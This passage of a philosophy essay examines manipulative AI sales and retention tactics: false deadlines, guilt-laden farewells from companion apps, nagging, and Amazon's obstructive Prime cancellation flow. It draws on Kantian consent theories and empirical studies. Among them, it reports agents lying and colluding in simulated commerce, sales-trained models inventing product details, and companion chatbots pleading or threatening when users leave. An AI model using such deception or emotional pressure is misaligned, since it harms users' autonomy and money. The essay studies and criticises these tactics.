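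*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of unprompted behaviour. It studied 20 simulations in which agents ran competing vending-machine businesses for a year. The agents had instructions to make a profit, which neither encouraged nor forbade deception. Of the 2,583 emails the agents sent each other, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats.

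The researchers give artificial urgency as an example of manipulation and don't count it separately, but it seems to have been rare. False claims made up about 65% of the misaligned emails and collusion about 21%, which leaves about 14% for manipulation and threats together, or less than 2% of all emails. Invented stock levels would count as false claims, but 84.5% of the false claims concerned past payments or deliveries. Of the 755 emails with a claim that the agents could have checked using their tools, only a fifth came straight after a check of any such claim. An agent that checks so rarely could easily announce a shortage without looking at the stock.

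These agents were writing to rival businesses, and might treat customers differently. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models as they tried to persuade a simulated person over up to 15 turns. It scored their use of 15 unethical tactics, including false scarcity, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). On tasks with harmless goals, GPT-4o's average across all the tactics rose from 0.24 to 0.29 when the researchers put the model itself under pressure, for example with a time limit or a penalty for failing. The models are now old and the increase is small, but it suggests that a company could make an agent more manipulative just by giving it a demanding target.

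Training for sales may have a similar effect. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found that training bargaining agents to maximise profit made them better at getting good deals but less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a model trained on feedback about its sales pitches described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. Neither result concerns deadlines, but a model that learns to invent product details could presumably learn to invent deadlines too.

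Urgency doesn't always sell. In an example from *Sell More, Play Less* (2026), an assistant followed up with a reluctant customer by mentioning a limited-time discount, then limited stock and a possible price rise. The simulated customer, played by a model trained on human dialogues, called this pushy and then asked the assistant to stop writing. It is unclear from the example whether the discount or the shortage was real.

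Researchers measuring false urgency should score pressure and falsehood separately. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this for customer service agents that offer store credit instead of a refund. The judge records whether the agent used pressure or urgency, and separately whether it said anything that contradicts company policy. An agent can do either without the other, as two versions of Ana's conversation show.

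### Two offers to Ana

In the first version, Ana reasons perfectly and the deadline is false. Full-price boxes are no longer worth it to her, but a month at half price would be worth $10 more than buying groceries. She has also heard of a rival meal kit, which she thinks is equally likely to be worth $14 more than groceries or no better than them. Finding out would take her an hour.

| What Ana does | Expected value if the offer stays open | Expected value if it ends in ten minutes |
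|---|---|---|
| Accepts now | $10 | $10 |
| Looks at the rival first | $12 | $7 |

If the offer stays open, she should look at the rival first, because she can come back. If it ends in ten minutes, she would lose it by looking, so she should accept now. The company always makes this offer to people who are leaving, so her real situation is the one in the first column. But the assistant has told her she is in the second, and she believes it because the company has been honest with her before. She accepts, and the lie costs her $2 on average, even though scarcity hasn't made her overvalue the boxes.

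In the second version, the offer really does end in ten minutes, and a month at half price is worth only $5 more to Ana than groceries. Looking at the rival is still worth $7 on average, so she should let the offer expire. Every minute, the assistant truthfully tells her how long is left and that she won't get this price again. She panics and accepts. This also costs her $2 on average, but she has no false beliefs about the offer.

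So an agent can rush Ana either by telling her something false without exploiting a bias, or by exploiting a bias without telling her anything false. On the bias-only view, only the second could count as using her merely as a means.

Most readings of Kant's rule give nearly the opposite result. The lie fails Korsgaard's test because it prevents Ana from choosing whether to contribute to the company's real end, and it fails O'Neill's because she has no chance to refuse the deception. On Kleingeld's account, her consent isn't genuine, and a company that gets it by lying can't be making its use of her conditional on genuine consent. Kerstein's condition also seems to apply, because the company can hardly believe that Ana could consent to the lie or share the end of keeping her from comparing prices.

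End sharing as practical rationality gives a less certain answer, because Ana would probably be willing to give up saving $2. The test may therefore miss small lies, which is a problem because companies can tell them to many people. The attitude accounts don't give a clear answer either, because the company may still have some scruples.

The countdown to a true deadline is harder to judge. The company seems to pass O'Neill's test because Ana knows the terms and can refuse by closing the chat, unless she is too panicked to do so. For the same reason, Kerstein's condition isn't met, though this doesn't show that the company is innocent. The messages do fail Korsgaard's stricter standard, because the company is using them to try to control Ana without appealing to her reason.

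On Kleingeld's account, the answer depends on whether the panic undermines Ana's consent. She would probably want to withdraw it once she had calmed down, and the company was counting on her to buy before then. That makes her consent doubtful, but the case against the messages is weaker than the case against the lie, because people often buy things in excitement and still stand by the purchase later. The company could show that it cared about her consent by letting her cancel for free the next day, which would also make the messages much less useful to it.

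### The parallel with the false promise

The case against the false deadline is especially strong because it follows Kant's example of the false promise so closely:

1. The borrower declares an intention he doesn't have, which is to repay the money. The company declares an intention it doesn't have, which is to withdraw the discount in ten minutes.
2. The lender hands over the money because he believes the borrower. Ana accepts the offer without looking elsewhere because she believes the assistant.
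3. Each plan depends on the other person's ignorance. If Ana knew the truth, she would look at the rival first.
4. So the lender can't agree to what the borrower is really doing, and Ana can't agree to what the company is really doing.
5. If this is why the borrower uses the lender merely as a means, the company uses Ana merely as a means too.

A false claim about stock fits slightly less well, because "only two left" misstates the amount of stock rather than an intention. This doesn't affect the later steps.

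The company's false deadline seems to be the same kind of wrong as a false promise to a lender, although Ana's smaller loss makes it less serious. The lender loses his money, while Ana gets exactly the box she ordered at the price she agreed to, and the discount is still there after ten minutes. But Kant's explanation doesn't depend on how much the lender loses. In an honest loan, as Kleingeld describes it, the lender adopts the borrower's end of using the money for a while. The false promise hides the borrower's real end from the lender. Ana likewise agrees to take a bargain before it disappears, when the company's real end is to get her to decide before she looks elsewhere.

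The first step is weakest when a language agent makes up the deadline, because it isn't clear that a model declares an intention or knows that it is lying. Li and colleagues looked for deceptive intent in the reasoning behind 131 emails with false claims and didn't confirm it in any of them, though they could read only summaries of the reasoning. But if the meal-kit company tells the assistant to announce a ten-minute limit, the parallel holds regardless of what the model intends or knows, because the company knows its own discount policy.

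### Do shoppers expect sales talk?

One could object that false urgency deceives nobody, because everyone knows that sellers exaggerate. "Only ten minutes left" would then be like a bluff in poker, and Ana could discount it as she would a claim to sell the world's best dinners.

This is sometimes right. In a market where people haggle, both sides may understand that a "final offer" invites another. The agents that Miceli-Barone and colleagues studied were bargaining in this way, and often misled each other about the prices they would accept. We might forgive some of this because each side could bluff. But Ana has come to customer service to cancel a subscription, not to haggle. The same assistant has given her reliable answers about portion sizes, and it has given her no sign that its statements about time are bargaining moves.

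Scepticism may not protect a customer, although the objection also assumes that it does. In the first version of Ana's conversation, she should accept now if she thinks the deadline is more than 40% likely to be real. Suppose she has read about the 2019 crawl and assumes that the 60% of timers that passed the test were honest. If she gives the assistant's deadline the same 60% chance of being real, she should still accept. So she can seriously suspect a lie, reason correctly and still do what the company wants. If customers ignored such claims altogether, sellers would have no reason to make them.

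Expecting sales talk doesn't give people much protection in practice either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that was promoting a random fifth of the books. Without a warning, 61.2% chose a promoted book. With a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels on those books, 55.5% did, a difference that was not statistically significant. The chatbots rarely invented facts outright, so the study didn't test false deadlines, but it shows that people can know a chatbot is selling something and still follow its advice.

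Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. After the researchers revealed which books the chatbot had been promoting, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, even in the group that had seen the warning and the labels. Most people stood by their choice, which somewhat supports the objection. But some people who knew they were hearing sales talk chose differently once they learned more about it, so we can't treat a customer's general expectation of sales talk as consent to whatever a seller says.

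## Confirmshaming and guilt when a user tries to leave

The assistant tells Ana that it would be a pity to give up on proper dinners for her children. The remark contains hardly any factual claim and no deadline she could check. If it keeps her as a customer, it does so by making her feel bad about leaving.

### From the button to the reproach

*Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a website's design as confirmshaming only if a shaming refusal, such as "No thanks, I prefer to stay uninformed", appears beside a neutral or positive way to accept. The shaming words must also be readable, so tiny or invisible text doesn't count. Unlike a hidden fee, which works best when nobody reads it, shaming has no effect unless the user reads it.

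The button also words the customer's refusal. To turn down the first-aid shop's notifications, customers had to click on a sentence saying that they would rather bleed to death. Ana types her own refusal, so a chat assistant has to put the reproach in its reply instead. That may well hurt more, because the assistant is using something Ana told it about her family, while a button shows the same joke to everyone.

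Mathur and colleagues say confirmshaming works through shame as well as the framing effect. Shame can lead Ana to stay even if the wording doesn't change how she judges the facts, because staying spares her an unpleasant feeling. It isn't clear how well shaming buttons work, but the comparisons in *SusBench* suggest that they are easier to avoid than a preselected subscription or a confusingly worded question.

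### Honest appeals to conscience

People can make us feel bad about a decision without shaming us. A doctor may rightly tell a patient that stopping treatment would be a mistake, and may mention the children who depend on the patient. The patient may feel guilty, perhaps with good reason. But the doctor is pointing to a fact that matters to the decision, and would stop urging the treatment if it no longer helped.

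The meal-kit assistant would presumably make the same remark to a parent who was leaving because she had learned to cook. The remark also falsely suggests that Ana must choose between the company's boxes and bad dinners, when she can buy groceries. On Klenk's account of manipulation, it matters whether the speaker chose the appeal because it would help the listener see a real reason. The doctor chose an appeal for that purpose, but whoever wrote the assistant's retention script probably didn't.

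However, an appeal can be true and still disrespectful. A doctor who says that only an idiot would stop treatment now may be giving sound medical advice, but is still shaming the patient. An in-between case is a charity that tells a departing donor, truthfully and only once, that a particular child will lose a school place. This seems fair, although the charity wants the money and knows that the donor will feel guilty.

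Wording alone won't always separate guilt-tripping from ordinary courtesy. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a method for evaluating AI assistants, includes a list of engagement hooks for a judge to look for. The list includes guilt language about the user's absence, such as "I was waiting for you", but also "Feel free to reach out anytime", which a nurse might say to a patient going home. The list is reasonable for catching assistants that encourage more use than anyone asked for, but many of the replies it catches wouldn't shame anybody.

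### What companion apps do at goodbye

Companion apps offer users a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, and some go much further than any shop in reproaching users who try to leave. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026) summarises a project in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied how these apps respond when users try to leave. They found that between 11% and 20% of users, depending on the data, say goodbye before they go. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas points out that these users are telling the app they are about to leave, which tempts any company that makes money from engagement to try to keep them there.

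The researchers first audited six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. A language model played the user. After four exchanges, it sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and two coders then sorted them.

On average, 37.4% of replies from the first five apps were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The average excludes Flourish, which focuses on mental health and produced no manipulative replies. Including it would lower the figure to 31%. An earlier version of the paper reported 43%, and the closing discussion of the revised version still describes the share as nearly half. The 37.4% figure is the one to use because it matches the revised counts for the individual apps, which total 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000.

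The researchers found six tactics and tested five in an experiment. They had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then choose a farewell to send. The companion answered with a neutral goodbye or one of the five tactics. Participants could then click a prominent button to leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
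|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that being left hurts it | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Coercive restraint | Implies that the user needs its permission to go | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
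| Ignoring the farewell | Carries on as if the user hadn't said goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral goodbye | Wishes the user a peaceful day | – | 0.23 | 16 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The often-quoted finding that manipulative farewells raise engagement by up to 14 times comes from the fear-of-missing-out reply, in which the chatbot said it wanted to say one more thing. That reply raised the average number of messages from 0.23 to 3.60, an increase of more than 14 times the neutral figure. Guilt had a much smaller effect. When the chatbot said "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", people sent an average of 0.93 messages and stayed about 26 seconds longer than after a neutral goodbye.

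Pressure may not explain all of these increases. The neutral reply closed the conversation, while most of the others invited an answer, and people tend to answer when spoken to. A friendly question without pressure would have been a useful second comparison.

A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the fear-of-missing-out reply worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen. In a third, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary app and rated, on a 100-point scale, how inclined they would be to stop using it. The neutral reply scored 46, the plea 70 and the restraint 74. The fear-of-missing-out reply scored 43, no worse than neutral. In the Harvard Gazette, De Freitas advised companies to consider dropping these tactics, or at least using only some of them. A company that kept only some would probably keep the fear-of-missing-out reply, which customers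 object to least and which holds them longest.

### Anger, curiosity and good manners

In the first experiment, participants also rated how angry, curious, guilty and entertained the reply had made them feel. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words for all five tactics, but not the extra time, which suggests that angry participants sent short, sharp answers. Curiosity explained the effect of the fear-of-missing-out reply on all three measures. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the increases. The evidence about feelings is weaker than the evidence that the tactics work, because the researchers assigned the replies at random but could only ask people about their feelings afterwards.

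These results raise a difficulty for the bias-only view. Someone who stays a few seconds to tell a chatbot that it is being creepy is not clearly reasoning badly. Neither is someone who stays to see what it will say next, since finding out takes only a moment. If neither person has fallen for a cognitive bias, the bias-only view implies that the app has not used them merely as a means, even if it was designed to keep them from leaving.

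People often want to know things they don't expect to enjoy, such as the result of a medical test. So a defender can't show that curiosity led the people who stayed astray by pointing out that they enjoyed the conversation no more than those who left. The defender would do better to argue that it is pointless to scold a program or be polite to it. The researchers coded 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative farewell. People answered politely in 43% of these, and in 54% of those where the chatbot had pleaded. One participant reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

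Perhaps these people were treating a machine as a person, against their better judgement. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), Michal Luria, one of the researchers behind the catalogue of chatbot dark patterns, says that nearly all users realise they are talking to a chatbot, but that knowing this doesn't change how they respond. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed the same thing in the 1990s with the Tamagotchi, a toy creature that died if its owner neglected it.

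This is the best argument that farewell tactics exploit a bias, but it applies too broadly. If the bias is responding to a chatbot as though it were a person, then a chatbot that wishes you a peaceful day exploits it too. A defender of the argument needs some way to separate a kind goodbye from one that pressures the user to stay. The natural way is to ask what the company is trying to get out of the user's response, which isn't a question about biases.

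Guilt may also matter more in long relationships than in a 15-minute chat with a stranger. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion as young adults. Most also shared extracts from their conversations. One woman had decided to delete her app after finishing an exam, but the companion's farewell made her wonder whether she should. Another spent her mornings swearing to her companion that she really loved it, because it kept asking. When a student told his companion he was tired of studying, it said it was worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began to comfort it.

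Chen and Hiniker say these designs exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships. That impulse, like Gretel's sympathy for the sulking Hansel, isn't a defect in reasoning. We can't tell from interviews with sixteen people how common such experiences are, especially since the researchers recruited online and approached some people who had already posted about their relationships. But the interviews show the effect of guilt in a way the experiments could not.

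### Can a guilty customer consent?

Under O'Neill's test, the question is whether Ana could have stopped the company's use of her by refusing. It seems that she could. She can see what the assistant is doing, and it will cancel if she repeats that she wants to cancel. Users can also close a companion app, even if the chatbot writes that it is grabbing them by the arm. Since consent seems possible in both cases, Kerstein's condition isn't met either.

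The plea "I need you" is different because it suggests that the program will suffer if the user leaves. The company has no good grounds for this claim. A user who believes it and stays to spare the chatbot pain is much like Kant's lender, who can't agree to what the borrower is really doing. Some users do seem to believe that chatbots have feelings. One woman Chen and Hiniker interviewed thought that her companion might be afraid of being ignored, and that it could feel alive only while she was talking to it. If a program really did suffer when people left, telling them so might be an honest appeal to conscience, though we would want to know why a company had built it that way.

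The curiosity hook keeps people in the conversation less when they perceive an intention to manipulate them, according to Harvard VPAL. So the hook depends partly on people not seeing its purpose, and Korsgaard condemns this sort of dependence on ignorance. Karpas reports that people are bad at detecting the tactic, although participants in the third experiment rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Shaming doesn't need to be concealed, because Ana can feel ashamed even when she knows exactly why the assistant mentioned her children.

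Her case therefore depends on whether deliberately making someone feel guilty spoils their consent even when nobody has lied. The argument that it does starts from the idea that her consent should express her own view of whether the boxes are worth the money. The company has made it harder to refuse by making her feel like a neglectful parent, which has nothing to do with the boxes. Some philosophers count such pressure as manipulation, and Kleingeld holds that manipulation rules out genuine consent.

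But people often agree to things out of guilt and mean it. A man whose aunt complains that he never visits may go mainly because he feels bad, and it would be strange to say he hasn't consented to the visit. If guilt always invalidated consent, the honest charity could never rightly accept a donation from someone it had made feel guilty.

The two cases may differ in whether the guilt survives reflection. The nephew may still think the next day that he ought to visit his aunt more. Ana, if she thinks about it the next day, will probably conclude that her children will eat well from the supermarket. She would then lose her guilt, which was her only reason for staying. So engineered guilt seems to spoil consent when it is undeserved and decides the matter, but not when the customer has other sufficient reasons for staying.

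The assistant can't tell which kind of customer Ana is, and the company may not care. If the company uses the remark because it works, whether or not the guilt is deserved, then on Kleingeld's account it is wrongly failing to make its use of Ana conditional on her genuine consent. This objection is weaker than the one to the false deadline, because the company does let her go if she insists. It also depends on the debatable claim that undeserved guilt makes consent less than genuine, whereas almost everyone agrees that a lie does.

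The argument is much stronger in extreme cases. When one of the women in the study by Chen and Hiniker wanted to break up with her companion, it threatened to kill itself. A user had created the character, basing it on someone with a mental illness in a book. The woman knew that it wasn't real, but the threat frightened her so much that she is now afraid to try another such relationship. She did leave, but if she had stayed out of fear, it would be hard to call that consent, even though she was always free to close the app.

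### Contempt

Kant's view that contempt is wrong even when nobody is used offers another diagnosis that doesn't depend on consent. In the passage of the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites for this view, Kant also asks us to respect how people reason, by assuming there is some truth in what they think instead of dismissing their mistakes as absurd.

The shaming button does almost exactly what Kant warns against. People decline notifications for sensible reasons, such as having too many already, and the button replaces their reason with an idiotic one. That is objectionable even if the button never changes anyone's mind. For the same reason, a doctor shouldn't call a patient an idiot, even when the doctor is right about the treatment.

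A company can express contempt through its wording even if it feels none and chose the wording because it did slightly better in a test. Similarly, a shop assistant who sneers at customers because the manager ordered it still insults them.

Contempt doesn't explain everything, though. A companion that says it exists solely for you is, if anything, flattering you, but it is wrong to suggest falsely that it will suffer if you leave. Kant's remark that contempt can be wrong even where nobody is used doesn't show that shaming is only an insult, because the meal-kit company is using Ana. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we can use people through their emotions, as when a politician uses voters' fear of crime to win support for more spending on police. The company is using Ana's love for her children in the same way.

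If the assistant's remark keeps Ana from leaving by making her feel undeserved guilt, the company has used her merely as a means. If the guilt isn't what keeps her, the company has probably still failed to treat her as an end, because it responded to a reasonable decision by suggesting that she is a bad parent. The second description needs fewer controversial assumptions and is more plausible for most shaming buttons.

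### Laughing it off

Many people don't take these messages seriously. One participant answered the chatbot's plea with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". On a patient-focused account, the app has hardly used this participant merely as a means, since the participant saw through the plea and was leaving anyway. The case resembles that of the office manager who thinks her colleague's threat is a joke. On an agent-focused account, the attempt would still count against the company. The contempt diagnosis also still applies, at least to the shaming button, because people who laugh at an insult are still its target.

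The plea took an average of 26 seconds of participants' time, and a rude button irritates people for a moment. Comparing a newsletter pop-up that calls you uninformed to Kant's example of a false promise makes the pop-up sound worse than it is. But it is still a minor wrong, and a company gives up very little by writing "No thanks" on the button instead.

The stakes are also higher for some users than for others. The 26-second figure comes from participants in a paid study who had used the chatbot for 15 minutes. For the woman who reconsidered deleting her app, the farewell was relevant to a decision about whether to end the relationship entirely. Chai and Replika have millions of users, according to the Harvard Gazette, and a company that sends all of them a guilt-inducing reply can expect some to take it seriously.

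### Washington State's HB 2225

Lawmakers have begun to deal with these tactics directly. The Washington State Legislature passed *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) in March, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) finds it more prescriptive than similar laws in California and Oregon, with additional requirements on engagement design.

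An operator that knows a user is under 18, or directs its companion chatbot to minors, must take reasonable measures to prohibit "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause the chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. The law lists eight such techniques rather than defining manipulation in general. They include excessive praise designed to foster attachment, encouraging minors to keep things from their parents, and asking for purchases as though the relationship depended on them.

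The fourth technique on the list, the needy goodbye, covers simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment in response to a user who wants to end a conversation, cut down on use or delete an account. The guilt here is the chatbot's, so a prosecutor or parent wouldn't have to show that the user felt any. The law also doesn't require that the technique exploit a cognitive bias. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, similarly recommends that companions never express jealousy, abandonment, neediness or distress when users disengage, and that users be able to leave without guilt.

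The curiosity hook, which held people longest in the experiment, is harder to classify under the law. A chatbot that offers to show a departing user a selfie isn't simulating distress. The law also covers "statements designed to discourage taking breaks", which might include the offer, but a company could argue that the chatbot was only making conversation. In testimony submitted while the bill was before the legislature, the Reason Foundation objected that the bill's definitions and requirements were vague (*Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended*, 2026).

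Adults get less protection because the ban on manipulative techniques covers only minors. Operators must tell adults at the start, and at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human, while minors must be reminded every hour. The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* urged lawmakers to extend the ban to all users because many adults are vulnerable too. If Luria is right that people respond emotionally to chatbots even when they know they aren't talking to a human, the reminders will do little to protect them from a needy goodbye.

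The ban wouldn't help Ana, who is an adult. It's also unclear whether her assistant is a companion chatbot. The law exempts customer service bots, but not those that sustain a relationship with a user across conversations and are likely to stir the user's emotions. An assistant that remembers a customer's children from a conversation last month and brings them up when she tries to cancel might not be exempt.

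## Nagging and obstruction

The assistant can keep Ana as a customer without lying to her or making her feel guilty. It can repeatedly ask whether she would like to pause, or it can send her to the telephone line. Both methods can work even if she knows what the company is doing. They need separate judgments because a customer who gives in to nagging eventually says yes, whereas the company can keep a customer who never makes the call even though she has only said no.

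### Reminders, new offers and repeated requests

Asking a second time isn't always nagging. A single "Are you sure?" helps people who pressed the wrong button. If the kitchen has already packed Ana's next box, the assistant should tell her before cancelling. And if she is leaving because the boxes are too big, she may welcome the offer of a smaller one.

Repeating the same request gives a user nothing new to consider. If she agrees the fourth time after refusing three times, she might have changed her mind in the seconds between requests, but it is more likely that she is tired of refusing.

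Language agents make nagging harder to judge because they can reword the same request each time or make a series of slightly different offers, such as a pause, then a discount, then a free dessert. It seems best to ask whether an offer responds to something the customer has said or to a change since she last refused. If she complained that the box was too big, offering a smaller one meets this test, but offering a free dessert probably doesn't.

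Amazon's old process for cancelling Prime, its paid membership, mixed useful offers with repetition. The US Federal Trade Commission sued over this process, and its *Complaint* (2023) describes each page. One page told customers about cheaper memberships for students and people on government assistance, which would be useful to a student who didn't know about them. But customers also had to get past four offers of a reminder before their next renewal and three buttons for keeping their membership.

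### How much persistence gains

Suppose each request has the same chance, *p*, of getting a yes from Ana. The chance that she has given in by the *n*th request is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Number of requests | If each has a 5% chance | If each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% |
| 4 | 19% | 34% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |

If each request to stay persuades 10% of the customers who hear it, a company that asks once keeps 100 of every 1,000 customers who try to leave, and a company that asks up to four times keeps about 344. The additional 244 customers all refused at least once before agreeing to stay.

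In practice, the chance would change between requests, falling if the people who are easiest to persuade say yes straight away and rising if people get tired. The formula also doesn't distinguish customers who have reconsidered from those who are worn out or have tapped the wrong button. Still, it shows why a company might ask again even when any one request is unlikely to work. An agent can ask again at almost no cost, whereas human sales staff cost money for every minute they spend asking, and most would be embarrassed to ask a tenth time.

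Giving in may be a mistake for some people, but it needn't be for Ana. Suppose a paused subscription restarts automatically, so agreeing to a pause leads to another month's fee and leaves her $6 worse off than cancelling. The time and irritation of each refusal are as bad for her as losing $1. From dealing with other companies, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant will ask three times and then cancel, and a 20% chance that it will ask thirteen times.

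She should refuse the first three requests. Even if she gives in to a fourth, this plan costs her only $4.20 on average, which is $3 for the refusals plus a one-in-five chance of losing $6. But once the fourth request arrives, she knows nine more will follow. Refusing all ten would cost $10 and giving in costs $6, so she gives in.

The company has exploited Ana's limited time and patience. Having limited time and patience isn't a cognitive bias, and someone who didn't care how she spent her afternoon wouldn't reason any better. The method also doesn't depend on hiding the number of requests. If the assistant told Ana at the start that it would ask thirteen times, she should give in immediately, because thirteen refusals would cost her $13.

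### Is a worn-out yes genuine consent?

Nagging is a hard case for Kleingeld's account. The assistant pauses Ana's subscription only after she agrees, so the company seems to make its use of her conditional on her consent. But the company's policy is to keep asking until the customer says yes, so it treats a refusal only as a reason to ask again.

According to Kleingeld, if someone refuses to be used, you must find acceptable means to your end, postpone it or give it up, unless morality requires you to pursue it. The company could say that it is merely postponing, as Instagram's "Not Now" button suggested. That would be fair if it asked Ana again next spring because the menu had changed, but strange if it asked again ten seconds later, since it would then be waiting for her resistance to drop rather than for her to have a better reason to agree.

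That counts against the company's principle, but we also need to know whether the yes it eventually gets is genuine. We often treat a reluctant yes as a real one. If a friend pesters you into coming to a party, you can't fairly complain afterwards that you never agreed. But few people would accept a yes to sex as genuine if it came only after ten refusals. Part of the difference is that more is at stake with sex. The friend also has some claim on your attention, and you may go partly because you see how much it matters to her.

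The company has very little claim on Ana's attention once she has told it she is leaving. It also creates the nuisance that it offers to stop if she agrees. This is a little like coercion, though the penalty for refusing is far too small to count as coercion in the usual sense. In the example with numbers, Ana agrees to a pause in order to end the conversation, and she would withdraw her agreement if the requests stopped. Her consent seems genuine but of poor quality. Kleingeld's account doesn't settle how poor consent can get before it stops being genuine.

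If Instagram's prompt had included "Don't ask again", a user who was tired of it could have ended the requests without agreeing to notifications. The prompts were an imposition without that option, but they pass O'Neill's test because refusing kept the notifications off each time.

Ana is in a worse position because she needs the assistant to do something. While it is asking about a pause, it isn't cancelling, and if she closes the chat in exasperation, the company will charge her next month. Each request therefore also adds a step before she can cancel. This kind of nagging is a form of obstruction, which makes the case against it stronger.

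### Needless steps and protective steps

Some steps that make it harder to leave protect the customer. Someone who deletes an account with ten years of photographs can't get them back, so a service can sensibly ask for confirmation and perhaps wait a few days before deleting it. A password check keeps a thief or a vindictive former partner from closing the account. Joshi and colleagues mention a researcher who turned off ChatGPT's "data consent" option and lost two years of work because the system deleted the whole history. They cite the case as an example of coercion, but it also shows why a clear warning is useful.

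Ana needs much less protection when she cancels a meal kit, since she can subscribe again in a minute if she regrets it. To tell whether a step protects her, we can ask what would go wrong without it, and whether something quicker would prevent that. A telephone call might confirm her identity, but she has already logged in. If the company demands proof of identity only from people who are leaving, that suggests the check isn't meant to protect them, since a stranger with Ana's card could have signed up in one click.

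Companies can also make it hard to leave by tying services together. Joshi and colleagues report that Google keeps some information about a person's use of its services until that person deletes their entire Google account. Someone who wants to remove every trace of their conversations with Gemini, Google's chatbot, may have to give up their email too. There may be technical reasons for part of this, but it goes well beyond asking someone to confirm that they want to delete their data.

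### Amazon and the Iliad

Amazon named its Prime cancellation process "Iliad". The FTC says that Amazon launched it in 2016 and barely changed it in the United States until spring 2023. Customers could join Prime with one or two clicks. To leave through the website, they needed at least six:

1. They opened the page for managing Prime.
2. They opened a menu labelled "Manage Membership".
3. They clicked "End Membership", which didn't end it but took them to the first page of Iliad. This page showed how much they had used Prime, with links to deals, films and music.
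4. They clicked "Continue to Cancel" and reached a page of other payment plans and discounts.
5. They clicked "Continue to Cancel" again and reached a page with five options, including a pause.
6. They clicked "End Now", the last option on that page.

Clicking one of the links to deals or films took customers out of the process without cancelling anything. Cancelling on a phone took at least eight pages and eight taps. Customers could also cancel through customer service, but people who had joined through Amazon's Fire TV couldn't cancel on the device.

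The FTC stresses that only one of the five final options ended the membership immediately. This is slightly unfair to Amazon, because another option, "End on [date]", also stopped future charges and let customers keep Prime until the end of the period they had paid for. But some of the labels were misleading. The *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington describes an earlier version of the first page in which the button for continuing read "Cancel My Benefits". After the European Commission raised concerns, Amazon changed this to "Continue to Cancel" in 2021, but didn't do so in the United States until October 2022. Iliad could therefore mislead customers as well as obstruct them, since a customer could have clicked "End Membership" and "Cancel My Benefits", then closed the page believing that she had left.

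An internal Amazon document gave the project's goal as improving the company's "ability to retain members who attempt to cancel their membership". A good discount would also retain members, so that goal alone doesn't prove obstruction. Inverse's *Are You Sure?* cites a Business Insider report that cancellations fell by 14% at one point after the launch, but the offers may have persuaded some of the customers who stayed.

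The FTC's evidence about people who started to cancel and didn't finish is more informative. Many of them left without clicking a button to keep their membership, perhaps by going to another page, and then used no Prime benefits for the next 90 days. People who had decided that Prime was worth keeping would presumably have used it. Amazon had its own evidence that customers could easily find, understand and complete the cancellation process, and that other digital subscriptions used similar processes.

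The US Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges. The judge adopted Amazon's definition of "simple" as readily understood or performed, and left a jury to decide whether Iliad met it. But he ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting customers' billing details before telling them all the terms of Prime. Before the trial, a spokesperson told Courthouse News that neither the company nor its executives had done anything wrong (*Judge deals Amazon costly defeat ahead of FTC trial*, 2025).

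The jury never decided the question, because the two sides settled on September 25, 2025, shortly after the trial began. According to the FTC, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers affected by unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation. The FTC doesn't say how many belong to each group, so we can't tell from the figure how many people Iliad kept from leaving.

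The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) requires that cancelling Prime not be "difficult, costly, confusing, or time consuming", and that customers be able to cancel through the same medium they used to join. Those eligible for refunds include people who began to cancel online but didn't finish, and people who accidentally accepted an offer to stay. Customers can make this mistake when they click too fast through repeated offers.

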